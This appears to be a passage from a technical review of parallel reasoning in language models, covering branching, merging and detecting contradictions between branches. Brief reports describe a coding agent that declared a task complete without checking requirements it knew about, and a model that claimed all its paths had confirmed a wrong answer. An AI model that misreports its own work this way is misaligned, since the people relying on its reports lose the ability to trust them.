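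The two designs differ in when the model can notice a contradiction. In a single text, each attempt can take account of the earlier ones. Parallel threads usually don't have access to each other's text until they join, so the model can't notice a conflict between them before then.

### Search inside one text

A model can have an earlier attempt in its context without using it. The best evidence is the four-in-a-row study by Chen and colleagues, in which the models' moves depended little on the replies they had written down. The games came from a 1,404-game tournament in which each of 27 models played every other model four times. The team built trees for only 14 of the models, because the other 13 reveal only summaries of their reasoning. GPT-5 extracted the trees, and on a sample they closely matched trees people had made by hand.

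On average, the models looked between 1 and 3.5 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, with experts looking further. The researchers had to infer what people were thinking, so the comparison is rough.

The team calls a model myopic if it ignores the replies it has written down. Suppose a formula that counts each side's threats gives the board a score of 5 after move A and 3 after move B. The opponent's best replies would lower these scores to −2 and 1. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, and a myopic player picks A.

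To measure how myopic each model was, the researchers fitted a mixture of the two rules:

(1 − γ) × score right after the move + γ × score after the best reply

With γ = 0 the player is fully myopic, and with γ = 1 it uses the whole tree. In the example, it picks A whenever γ is below 0.4. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. A myopic player can still block a threat that is already on the board, and models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more often.

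The paragraph-deletion test covered three of the models. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns, while deleting the longest passage about a rejected move changed it in at most 1.2%. Restoring only the paragraphs on the chosen move and its immediate effect reduced the changes to between 2.5% and 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered that by at most 2.1 percentage points.

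The reasoning therefore affected the choice, but mainly through its shallowest part. A model could write down a reply that refutes its preferred move and still play that move. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be sensible if the model's predictions become unreliable further ahead. It is unknown whether models treat contradictions in a proof or a plan the same way.

### How much ordinary reasoning could run in parallel

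In *Multiverse*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) looked for branches in ordinary reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Over 98% of the texts contained steps that could have run in parallel, at about seven places per text. About 79% were part branches, such as separate cases or subtasks, and 19% were rival branches, such as different ways to solve the problem. Rival branches made up about 21% for R1 and 10% for Gemini.

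Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Parason*, where they classified the steps that could run in parallel in the reasoning of nine models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rival branches made up the majority of these steps for every model, from 50.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. R1's share was 73.8% on that exam and 68.5% on a set of mathematics problems, both more than three times the Multiverse figure for the same model.

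The two teams used different problems and counted different units, but the types of branch are also hard to tell apart. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model has to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. It splits the work into multiplying something by 6, dividing 9 × 10, and looking for simpler alternatives. The team labels these as subtasks, which it defines as branches that must all contribute to the answer. Only the division led to 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24, however, so they could equally count as rivals. The exact shares are therefore uncertain. The more reliable finding is that all nine models had a higher share of rival branches on the harder set.

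### One fork and one join

Models don't mark these branches on their own. When Yang and colleagues described the parallel format to R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them to use it, the models marked about 90% fewer branches than their ordinary reasoning contained. The team therefore trained a model to do it. One of the training examples needs the number of times each prime divides 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. A fork and join works like this:

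1. The model writes ordinary text until it reaches a point where it can branch. There it writes a tag that opens a parallel block, then a goal and a one-line outline for each path, such as "Prime 2" and "Prime 3".
2. The program running the model counts the outlines and starts a path for each. Every path can read the text before the fork, including the goal and all the outlines.
3. The model writes the paths at the same time, and a mask hides each path from the others. One path finds 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 for prime 2, and another finds 6 + 2 = 8 for prime 3.
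4. Paths that finish early wait for the rest.
5. The program joins the stored computations of all the paths into one sequence. The model can now read every path in full. It writes a conclusion listing the results, closes the block and continues as before.

Some earlier systems passed only a short summary of each thread to the merge, which could leave out the detail that reveals a conflict. Multiverse passes each path to the merge in full, and the model can still read the paths after the conclusion.

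Two features of the design may still make conflicts between paths harder to handle. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the training data by rewriting 1,000 ordinary pieces of reasoning into the parallel format. It removed words such as "alternatively" and any mention of another path, so the examples never show one path disputing another. The paths in a parallel block also all start at the same position in the text, so no path comes after another and corrects it, as a sentence beginning with "wait" corrects earlier text in ordinary reasoning.

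Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples for three hours. It solved 53.8% of the 2024 AIME and 45.8% of the 2025 one. The same model trained on the ordinary version of the reasoning solved 54.6% and 45.0%, so branching made little difference to accuracy. Branching also saved little time, because most of the reasoning still ran in sequence. On these contests, the model wrote only 15% to 18% more tokens than it would have in the same number of sequential steps.

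Parason's model learns to use both types of branch and runs about 1.7 times as fast as ordinary reasoning, with similar accuracy. When rival branches join, it keeps the text of all of them, including the failed ones, so any contradictions between them enter the text that the model continues from.

### Native Parallel Reasoner

Multiverse's model learned from reasoning that stronger models had written in sequence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Parallel Reasoner*, wanted a model to develop its own ways of branching. They started from versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and trained them in three stages on 8,000 problems:

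1. The model earns rewards for right answers and for using the parallel format. It still writes everything in sequence, so later paths can read earlier ones.
2. The model from stage 1 solves the problems many times. A program keeps only the solutions with the right answer and the right format, and the starting model trains on them with the paths hidden from each other.
3. The model runs its paths in parallel and earns rewards for right answers alone.

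The gradual approach matters because the starting model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 47.5% to 17.5% when it was forced to use the format immediately. The table shows the results for one version of Qwen3. The "sequential" model had similar reward training without branching. The last column averages scores over eight tests.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 31.0% | 63.7% |
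| Trained on Multiverse-style examples | 42.9% | 20.8% | 50.1% |
| Sequential | 49.2% | 26.3% | 62.0% |
| Native Parallel Reasoner | 50.4% | 30.8% | 65.0% |

Native Parallel Reasoner beat the sequential model by three points on average, but it beat the model it started from by only 1.3 points. The gain was much larger for a weaker version of Qwen3, whose average rose from 39.9% to 64.4%.

The bigger benefit is speed. On the 2025 AIME, the model wrote 2,980 tokens per second, 4.6 times the sequential model's 647. On an easier contest, the ratio was 2.9. These figures measure writing speed, so the time saved per answer is smaller if branching makes the model write more. The model used parallel paths on every test problem, whereas Multiverse's 32-billion-parameter model did so on 65% of the 2025 AIME.

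#### The takeaway

Each parallel block ends with a "takeaway", in which the model has to compare the paths, combine their findings and decide what to do next. In one published example, the model must find which values of x are allowed in a formula with nested logarithms. The answer is every x between 2 and 102 except 12. In two of the three paths, the model correctly excludes 12. In the third, it wrongly limits x to values below 10, so it concludes that 12 needs no special treatment.

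In the takeaway, the model worked through the conditions again, briefly wrote the range from 2 to 102 with no gap, then settled on the right answer. It then opened a second block to check the result, with one path testing values of x and the other reviewing the conditions. The model overcame a contradiction between paths here, but it had two correct paths to draw on and a problem small enough to redo from scratch.

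A check isn't independent if it can read the answer it is checking. In the other published example, which asks for an angle in a triangle, three paths agreed on 106 degrees and the model opened a second block to verify it. One checking path's geometry became muddled, and it concluded that the answer stood because the other approaches showed no contradiction. The angle is 106 degrees, but that path hadn't confirmed it.

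#### One bad plan, many bad branches

Wu and colleagues say the model usually fails because a wrong overall plan spreads through many branches, or because a branch grows too long and accumulates errors. They don't give a count, but the first cause follows from the design. Every path reads the same plan before it starts, so the paths can all repeat its mistake and agree with each other.

Adding more paths can't fix an error in the plan they share. Suppose the plan is wrong 10% of the time, in which case every path fails, and each path is right 80% of the time when the plan is good. A vote over five paths is right about 94% of the time when the plan is good, or about 85% overall. Even a thousand paths couldn't get past 90%. A takeaway might do better than a vote if the model questions the plan, but comparing the paths gives it no reason to, because they don't disagree about the plan.

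### When branches become copies

Paths can also become too alike through training. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, reproduced Parallel-R1, an earlier model that learned parallel thinking from rewards, and collected 1,156 of its parallel blocks. GPT-5-mini rated the similarity of the two paths in each block and gave 61.8% of the pairs a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, so most were close to the same reasoning in different words.

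Their explanation is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't favour trying a second approach. The same model writes every path, so training strengthens whichever approach works most reliably, and all the paths increasingly use it.

In one of their examples of this harm, the problem asks how many complex numbers z satisfy z⁵ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The correct answer is 7. Before branching, the model moved a term across an equation twice and got 8. It then opened two paths that both used the faulty equation and also got 8, and it wrote in its summary that all paths had confirmed the answer.

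Agreement between two paths adds evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each path is right 60% of the time. If two independent paths agree, their shared answer is right with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If the second path copies the first, the probability stays at 60%.

Qian and colleagues' remedy is to give the model a small bonus, on top of the reward for a right answer, if its paths begin with different tokens. They apply the bonus in only two of every ten training steps so that training doesn't favor different paths over right answers. They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, with each path generated without access to the others.

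| Test | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| MATH | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The gains are small, and close to zero on the 2025 AIME. The advantage is clearer with many attempts. Given 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 57.0% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once, compared with 50.9% without the bonus.

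The paths did become more different in wording, with the distance between them rising from about 0.55 to about 0.91 on a scale where 0 means the same vocabulary and 1 means no words in common. The reasoning may not differ as much, since, as the team acknowledges, a path can open with another word and then follow the same method. In their showcase solution to the complex-number problem, one path is algebraic and the other is supposedly geometric, but both rely on the step from r⁴ = 1 to r = 1. That run also made no mistake before branching, so it doesn't show that different paths would have caught the error.

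### Threads that share while they run

Branches without access to each other's text often repeat work. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Share More, Search Less*, ran 64 branches on the same contest problem and found that, over time, the branches increasingly duplicated each other's discoveries. Their remedy, Collaborative Parallel Thinking, gives the branches a shared pool of notes. After every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short notes from each branch, such as intermediate results and counterexamples. A program drops notes that closely resemble existing ones and adds up to 512 notes from the pool to every branch's prompt.

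The method normally lets the branches work alone until the rate of new notes falls below 40% of its initial value. Starting to share earlier or later changes how often a single branch is right, as the table shows for Qwen3-4B.

| Sharing begins | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| When new notes fall below 40% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| When new notes fall below 30% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

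Wang and colleagues think early sharing pushes the branches in the same direction before they have explored enough. With the normal timing, the method was more accurate than independent sampling in the same amount of time. Qian and colleagues also found a small advantage for isolation. With their bonus, paths hidden from each other averaged 51.3% over seven measures, compared with 49.3% when later paths could read earlier ones.

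The pool could help with contradictions, because a counterexample from one branch can reach the others before they finish. But nothing checks a note before it goes out, so a false one can spread just as easily. The filter for duplicates compares the general meaning of notes, so it could well drop "x = 12 is not allowed" as a repeat of "x = 12 is allowed", since both are about the same thing in almost the same words. Wang and colleagues did not test for this.

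Threads can also send messages to particular threads instead of to everyone. In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to solve Sudoku with one thread per cell. When a thread works out its digit, it sends the digit to the threads for the cells in the same row, column and block, so those threads can rule it out before writing it. This method solved all the 9 × 9 test puzzles in 15 seconds each on average, while threads that reported only to a central parent solved 93% in 60 seconds. On 25 × 25 puzzles, it solved 72%. All the puzzles could be solved by filling in one forced cell at a time, and the rules of Sudoku determine which threads need to exchange messages.

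For open-ended tasks, the model has to decide that for itself. Liu and colleagues tried this on LongBench-v2, a set of questions about very long documents, using larger models without special training. Each thread reads one part of the document and sends a summary to a parent thread, which can then send questions to any of the threads reading the document. With Qwen3-30B, this messaging method answered 37.8% of questions correctly, taking 61 seconds per question. A method whose threads disappear after reporting got 29.7% in 106 seconds. With a stronger model, the two methods were about equally accurate, and the messaging method took less than half the time. But on questions about computer code, the messaging method did much worse with the stronger model, at 28% against 52%.

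Keeping threads available could help with contradictions. If two summaries give different dates, the parent can query the threads that processed the passages, because those passages are still in their context. The experiments measured only accuracy and time, so they don't show how often the parent did this.

In the closest form of sharing, each thread reads the others' text token by token. In *LaneRoPE*, Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) change the position encoding so that the model can tell which thread a token came from, and report higher accuracy on mathematics when the length of each thread is limited. To teach the threads to cooperate, they had a model play several assistants working on one problem, and kept only the conversations in which every assistant reached the right answer. The training examples therefore include none that end with one assistant right and the others wrong.

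Threads that share text still need a merge. According to *Second Thought* (2026), a paper on agents that reason while they act, the branches in all these designs remain separate attempts or parts, and an explicit step has to reconcile their results.

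## How contradictions get past the merge

Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* that tree of thoughts and graph of thoughts have no safeguard against branches that contradict each other. Both methods keep their reasoning as running text, without an explicit state, so "contradictions across branches accumulate without detection", the team writes.

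A system that reasons in rounds adds something, such as a new branch, and then consolidates what it has, for instance by merging. Resolving a conflict during consolidation requires identifying which claims conflict, and running text doesn't mark them.

The paper contains no experiment. It mainly addresses when such a system should stop reasoning, and its one worked example tracks two numbers, the system's confidence and its remaining uncertainty, across five invented pieces of evidence. The example has no branches and no claims that could conflict. Guha and colleagues call the example expository and leave testing to later work. They cite an experiment for the related claim that models often fail to improve an answer by revising it, but none on contradictions between branches.

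The claim is too strong if taken literally, because the olympiad agent caught a wrong minus sign by reading two solutions side by side, with no record of claims. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nothing in these methods makes the model check for contradictions when it merges branches, so whether it finds one depends on the model, its prompt and what the branches contain. How often contradictions survive has to be measured.

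### What each kind of merge compares

An evaluator that scores one branch at a time misses any conflict between branches, such as the one between the flight and the hotel booking.

A vote compares only the final answers, not the claims behind them. Suppose the question is whether a shop should order more umbrellas. One chain may answer no because the week will be dry, and another because heavy rain will keep customers at home. The vote counts the two chains as agreeing, although their weather forecasts contradict each other.

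Voting on each claim separately can create a contradiction that no branch contained. Suppose a party can happen on Saturday only if both the hall and the band are free.

| Branch | Is the hall free? | Is the band free? | Hold it on Saturday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every branch is consistent, but the majority answers are that the hall is free, the band is free and there is no party. Researchers who study group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. Any method that keeps the most common version of each step can produce this result.

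Selection avoids this problem because it returns one branch intact, but it also discards any sign that other branches disputed the answer, such as the warning about the bridge.

In synthesis, the model reads the branches together, so it can notice a conflict, but the prompt may not direct it to look for one. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for a system that merges the work of several agents (models that use tools such as web search). The mathematics prompt instructs the merging model to solve the problem and provides the earlier solutions for reference, without mentioning disagreement. The prompt for research questions does instruct the model to compare the candidate answers, but if two of the three agents give the same plausible answer, the model should use it directly and not verify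 it with tools. This saves computation, but a plausible answer that two agents based on the same false premise would pass unchecked.

Some designers choose a merging method based on the model's capability. In Yang and colleagues' method for answering questions about videos, the strongest models write a merged answer freely, while weaker models go through several rounds of conversation and a vote.

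### One dinner, two guest lists

Suppose a company asks for a staff dinner and adds that partners are welcome. The branch finding the venue counts only the staff and books a hall for 80 guests at £800. The branch arranging the food also expects 40 partners and orders 120 meals at £20 each, or £2,400.

The merged plan serves 120 dinners in a hall for 80, even though both branches deserve their high scores. Evaluators score the venue branch highly because the hall is available, affordable and near the office, and the catering branch highly because the menu is good and fairly priced. The total of £3,200 also fits the £3,500 budget.

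Whether the merging model can notice a contradiction depends on what the branches pass on. If both branches include the number of guests, the prompt contains 80 and 120, and a careful model should catch the conflict. If the venue branch passes on only "the Oak Room, £800, deposit paid", the prompt doesn't contain the 80. Even a very capable model then can't find the conflict by reading the prompt, though it could look up the size of the room.

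Such conflicts can build up quickly. Suppose five branches each have to settle the same unstated assumption, which has two options, and each independently picks the more usual option with probability 0.9. All five agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of merges contain a conflict. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a difference between part branches and rival branches.

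| Branches | A plan that uses every branch contains a conflict | A vote picks the usual option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 99.1% |
| 9 | 61% | 99.9% |

Adding branches makes the vote more reliable, but it also makes a plan that combines the branches more likely to contain a conflict. Each unstated assumption raises that likelihood further. With five branches and three independent assumptions of this kind, about 79% of combined plans contain at least one conflict.

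Real branches may agree more often, since they usually come from the same model and start from the same request. If each picks the usual option with probability 0.99, only about 5% of five-branch plans contain a conflict. Stating the number of guests in the request should prevent this particular conflict altogether. The merging model may also catch some conflicts, and if it catches four out of five, the 41% falls to about 8%.

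### Merging long searches

The nearest evidence on how such merges fail comes from agents that search the web. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each question, with up to 100 searches and page visits per run. Eight such runs are too long to fit in one prompt, so earlier methods gave the merging model only the final answers or a summary of each run.

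The AggAgent method leaves the runs outside the prompt and gives the merging model tools for reading them. One tool fetches the final answers, another searches a run for keywords, and a third returns a chosen stretch of a run in full. The model first reads the final answers to see where they agree and disagree, then looks up the evidence behind the disputed points and writes its own answer. This comes closer to a deliberate check for contradictions than the other merges. But because the model starts from the final answers, it could easily overlook a conflict that appears only in the middle of two runs.

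The table shows average scores over six tests, for three open models that each did both the searching and the merging.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Run with the highest stated confidence | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Model reads the final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| Model reads summaries of the runs | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
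| AggAgent | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

Voting works on only three of the six tests, so its average uses the single-run score for the other three. AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, while summarising them added 41%.

Some of the gain seems to come from letting the model follow up on what it finds. Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler method that searches the runs once, puts the most relevant passages in the prompt next to the final answers, and has the model write an answer. With the best of three search techniques for each model, this method scored 1.0 to 3.8 points below AggAgent. It could read the same evidence but could not search again when two runs disagreed.

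Selecting a single run did especially badly on the two tests that ask for long written answers, where the agent's confidence in a run had almost no relation to the quality of the answer. On the medical questions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 9.9 when the program picked the most confident run and 28.0 with AggAgent. No single run had most of the good points.

The team then read MiniMax-M2.5's failures by hand, looking only at questions where at least one of the eight runs was right but AggAgent was still wrong. Most of the cases came from Humanity's Last Exam and from DeepSearchQA, whose questions ask for a complete list of answers. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of cases. The paper reports 45 cases for DeepSearchQA, but its scores and nearly all its percentages are consistent with 26.

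| What went wrong | Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model didn't find the decisive passage | 2 | 3 |
| It found the passage but misread or ignored it | 13 | 15 |
| A plausible but wrong run misled it | 2 | 3 |
| It didn't combine the partial evidence | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 26 |

The third row, which the team calls a failure to resolve a conflict, accounts for about a tenth of the cases on each test, while misreading accounts for well over half. This suggests that contradictions are not the main weakness of merging, at least for this kind of task.

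It is weaker evidence about merging in general, because all eight runs tried to answer the same question and so were rival branches. The hand-labelled cases also leave out the two tests with long written answers, where contradictory claims could appear in the same text. The categories are hard to separate, because a model that ignores a correct passage in one run may do so because another run contradicts it.

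### An early mistake in a running summary

The order in which evidence arrives can also hide a contradiction. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent in which one model alternates between two roles. As Planner, it reads the question and a running summary and chooses the next search. As Synthesizer, it reads the results and rewrites the summary. The old search results are then removed from the context, so each rewrite is a small merge of the summary with new evidence.

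Wu and colleagues read a sample of failed runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions that take many web searches to answer. In some of them, the search engine had returned conflicting results and the Synthesizer had put a wrong but authoritative-looking source into the summary. The model then tended to search for support for the mistake, and it interpreted correct evidence in light of it. Wu and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people.

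They suggest that the Synthesizer check new evidence against the summary and search again whenever the two conflict. They have not tested this, and they don't say how many runs failed this way. But the Synthesizer's role already included resolving inconsistencies, so giving a model that job doesn't guarantee it will do it.

This agent runs one search at a time and has no parallel branches, but a program that merges branches in pairs could fail in a similar way. A claim kept in an early merge reaches the later ones as settled text, without the evidence against it. The same study also found summaries that recorded two people or things correctly but omitted how they were related. The final answer was then wrong even though the agent had found every fact it needed. As in the Oak Room problem, the merge can't use or check what the text leaves out.

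### Where the risk is small

Rival branches rarely carry a contradiction into the answer if the answer is short. A vote over forty chains returns one number, which can be wrong but can't contradict itself. Branches that each handle part of the problem are also safe if they make no claims that could conflict, as when each one sorts part of a list.

Merging models also sometimes handle conflicting branches well. In the study by Liu and colleagues, three agents built on the open model Qwen3-14B worked on each question, and a version of the same model merged their work. To save time, it reads the agents' stored computations instead of their text. It beat a vote on seven of the eight tests where a vote was possible. On the 2024 AIME, it solved 63.3% of the problems, compared with 30.0% for the vote. The comparison puts voting at a slight disadvantage because ties counted as wrong, and ties are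 common with only three agents.

One of their examples asks for the number of triples of whole numbers, zero included, that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. The agents answered 2, 100 and 200, all wrong, so no vote or selection among these answers could have returned the right one. But one agent had shown that at least one of the three numbers must be 100, and the merging model picked out that step and finished the count. If the first number is 100, the other two add up to 200, which is possible in 201 ways. The same holds for the second and third numbers, giving 603. That total counts the triple 100, 100, 100 three times, so the answer is 601.

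In another example, the question is what a character in a television clip replies to "Isn't that hot?" The agents gave three different answers. The merging model chose "Extremely", reasoning that one agent had found this line in a web search while another had failed to open the video. It judged the answers by where they came from, although it had no structured record of sources.

Disagreement can also prompt a check. When the agents gave the ages 3, 5 and 6 for a puzzle based on an image of sheet music, the merging model tried to open the image. The file was missing, so the check failed, but the model probably wouldn't have tried if all three agents had given the same wrong answer. The team chose these examples to illustrate what the system can do, so they don't show how often these things happen.

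### Conflicting assumptions in code

Code offers a better test of part branches, because a test suite can show whether the parts fit together. Agents that work on different parts of a program make assumptions about each other's work, as the venue and catering branches did. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studies pairs of changes to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The typical failure is that each change passes its tests alone but the two fail when combined. For example, one agent might change what a shared function returns while another writes new code that expects the old result. The two changes can be in different files, so a tool that compares only the text won't flag a conflict.

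The researchers demonstrated this with 12 real functions from Django. They deliberately wrote the breaking changes and required the agent to call the affected functions, so the study shows the failure occurs but not how common it is in everyday work. Some experiments also tested communication between agents, but only with complete descriptions of finished changes. Agents that are still working could share only plans, unfinished changes or summaries.

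*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) similarly defines a conflict as two proposals that each pass a check alone but fail it together. In its tasks, only one of two neighbouring modules should apply a given data transformation. If neither does, both agents may add it, so the program applies it twice. In the next round both agents may remove it, returning the program to its starting point. In one run that accepted every proposal, the remaining error fell from 21 to 5 and stayed there. A rule that tested the proposals separately and assigned the transformation to one module reduced the error to 0.

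Across the two models in the study, the method of merging parallel work affected the outcome only on conflicts of this kind. Tasks this small, though, were best given to a single agent, which solved all of them, usually in one call. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the single agent cost about a quarter as much as the teams that tested their proposals.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) provides the most direct measurement, separating contradictory tasks from complementary ones. The table shows how often agents succeeded when they worked in parallel without knowing about each other.

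| How the program combined their work | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the changes one after another | 10% | 51% |
| Merging them with a standard tool | 14% | 54% |
| Having a model reconcile them | 16% | 54% |

The success rate on contradictory tasks was less than a third of the rate on complementary ones, whichever way the program combined the work. With Claude Opus 4.8, the choice of merge made no significant difference. With the open models, reconciliation raised success on contradictory tasks from 9% to 19%. The best parallel arrangement with reconciliation reached 28%, compared with 60% when one agent handed its work to another, so the contradictory tasks were not simply too hard.

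These results support the weaker version of Guha and colleagues' claim. A capable model that merged finished work recovered only a small part of what the agents lost by working separately. Code may be an unusually severe test, because one wrong assumption can break a whole program, while a report with one contradiction may still be useful. It is also unclear how many failures came from conflicts the reconciling model missed and how many from conflicts it found but couldn't repair.

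Failures of coding agents suggest how such conflicts arise. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes how Kimi Code, a coding agent, had to rebuild a software library. Some sub-agents wrote the library and others wrote its tests, without a complete shared description of the functions both groups needed. In another case, four sub-agents wrote separate modules, and the main agent declared the task complete without verifying requirements it knew about.

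Merge tools can automatically detect textual conflicts, in which two changes affect the same lines or files. According to *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), proposed changes from separate instances of the same coding agent had a textual conflict rate of 19.8%. About 42% of the conflict signals were disagreements about whether a file should exist, such as one agent deleting a file that another was editing.

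Similar checks work on ordinary prose, within limits. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for agents that edit shared text, rejects an edit if the text it relied on has since changed. In a test with 45 conflicting pairs of edits, it caught every conflict, and the agents succeeded on their second attempt. As an alternative, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini merge each pair twice. In two-thirds of the cases, the two results shared less than 60% of their words. Different wording doesn't prove different claims, but it means that a contradiction the model resolves in one run might survive in the next.

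S-Bus compares versions of a text but doesn't check the text's claims. If the venue branch writes 80 in one section and the catering branch writes 120 in another, and neither relied on the other's section, both edits would presumably go through.

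## Detecting contradictions between branches

Merging often misses contradictions, so a builder may want a separate check for them. The builder then has to decide what to extract from each branch, what to compare, what kind of judge to use, and whether to check before the merge, during it or on the finished answer.

### What to extract

When a program extracts a claim from its branch for a checker to compare, the claim can lose the context that shows what it applies to. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in collections of workplace rules, where "The supervisor shall approve all requests" might be about leave, overtime or purchases. They had a model add a sentence before each clause stating what the clause covers and whom it applies to. In a university's regulations with planted conflicts, this raised the share of conflicts for which a search ranked a matching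 clause in its top 20 from 74% to 98%. In a local government's policies, the share rose only from 80% to 81%.

Their definition of a contradiction shows why these limits matter. Two rules contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't conflict, because no employee falls under both. Likewise, "the hall holds 80" and "the hall holds 200" conflict only if they are about the same hall.

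### What to compare

Suppose eight branches make ten claims each. They form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs of branches, and each pair of branches has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of claims, so there are 2,800 pairs of claims to check. A checker that flags 1% of consistent pairs raises about 28 false alarms.

| Branches | Pairs of branches | Pairs of claims | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
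| 4 | 6 | 600 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 2,800 | 28 |
| 16 | 120 | 12,000 | 120 |

If the eight branches contain five real contradictions and the checker finds four, only 4 of its 32 flags are right. Most pairs of claims have nothing to do with each other, so it helps to discard those first. Sami and colleagues did this for the local government's 100 documents, whose 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs:

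1. For each clause, a search finds the 50 clauses with the most similar meaning.
2. A model writes a sentence that would contradict the clause. The program ranks the 50 again by their similarity to both the clause and this invented opposite, and keeps 25. About 31,000 pairs remain.
3. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, screens the pairs in batches and keeps anything that might be a contradiction. This left 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 planted conflicts.
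4. A stronger model judges each remaining pair separately.

In step 4, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 real conflicts and raised 29 false alarms when it read only the two clauses. When it also read the five clauses on either side of each, it confirmed 76 real conflicts and raised 5 false alarms. False alarms fell because an exception to a rule often comes in the next sentence. These counts exclude pairs that joined a planted clause to the wrong partner, so a reviewer would see more flags.

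A simpler method is to give a model a whole document and ask for every contradiction in a single prompt. Tested this way, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of their flags were correct.

Contradictions between branches are more like conflicts between documents than conflicts within a single document. In the local government's policies, the models found 82% to 94% of the conflicts within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The gap was smaller for the university's regulations. In most of the conflicts GPT-5.1 missed, it treated the two clauses as covering different situations.

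### What judges, and when

If two branches fill in the same entry, such as the number of guests, a program can compare the values without a language model. Comparing prose requires a judge that understands it. Sami and colleagues found that a small classifier trained to spot contradictory sentences did much worse than GPT-5.1. On a local government's policies, it found 62 of the 100 conflicts and raised 41 false alarms.

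Letting the judge search the documents while it compared a pair didn't help either, and this agent did worse than a model that read only the neighbouring clauses. The team says one reason is that the extra material gave the agent ways to explain away real conflicts.

The method also found contradictions that nobody had planted. Four models voted on the candidates, and people who checked the shortlist against the original policies confirmed three conflicts at the university and two in the personnel rules of a US federal department. In one of the university conflicts, two policies required different forms for the same discrimination report.

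The timing of a contradiction check limits what it can find. A checker that runs before the merge has every claim and can return to the branch that made it, but it may check claims that the merge would have dropped. During the merge, the model reads the branches anyway, so checking adds little work, but the model has to look for conflicts while writing an answer.

Checking the finished answer takes far fewer comparisons, since a plan with 20 claims has only 190 pairs. But this check can only find conflicts that remain in the plan. If the merging model silently chose 120 guests over 80 and adjusted everything else to match, the plan is consistent and passes, even if 80 was right.

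### Three claims that agree two by two

Comparing pairs is not enough, even with a perfect judge. Suppose three branches each supply one claim about an event:

- Over 100 guests means Hall B.
- There are 120 guests.
- The event is in Hall A.

Three claims can be contradictory even when every pair is consistent. For example, the claims might be that an event is in Hall A, that 120 guests will attend, and that Hall A holds at most 100 people. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. A checker that compares only pairs would correctly pass each pair and miss the contradiction.

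Checking every set of three claims takes a lot of computation. The 80 claims in the earlier example form 82,160 such sets, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 820 false alarms, and some conflicts appear only when four or more claims are combined. It takes less computation to have a model write out what follows from the claims before comparing them. For example, the rule and the guest count together imply Hall B, which conflicts directly with Hall A. This works only if the model combines the right claims. A solver can test a whole set at once if someone has translated the claims into a form it can read.

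### How well models notice

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (June 2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues tested whether models notice when the relations they are given can't all be true. Each relation gave the position of one fictional place relative to another, such as a number of units east and north. There were as many relations as places, so the conflict probably lay in a loop. For example, "B is east of A", "C is east of B" and "A is east of C" can't all be true, though any two of them can.

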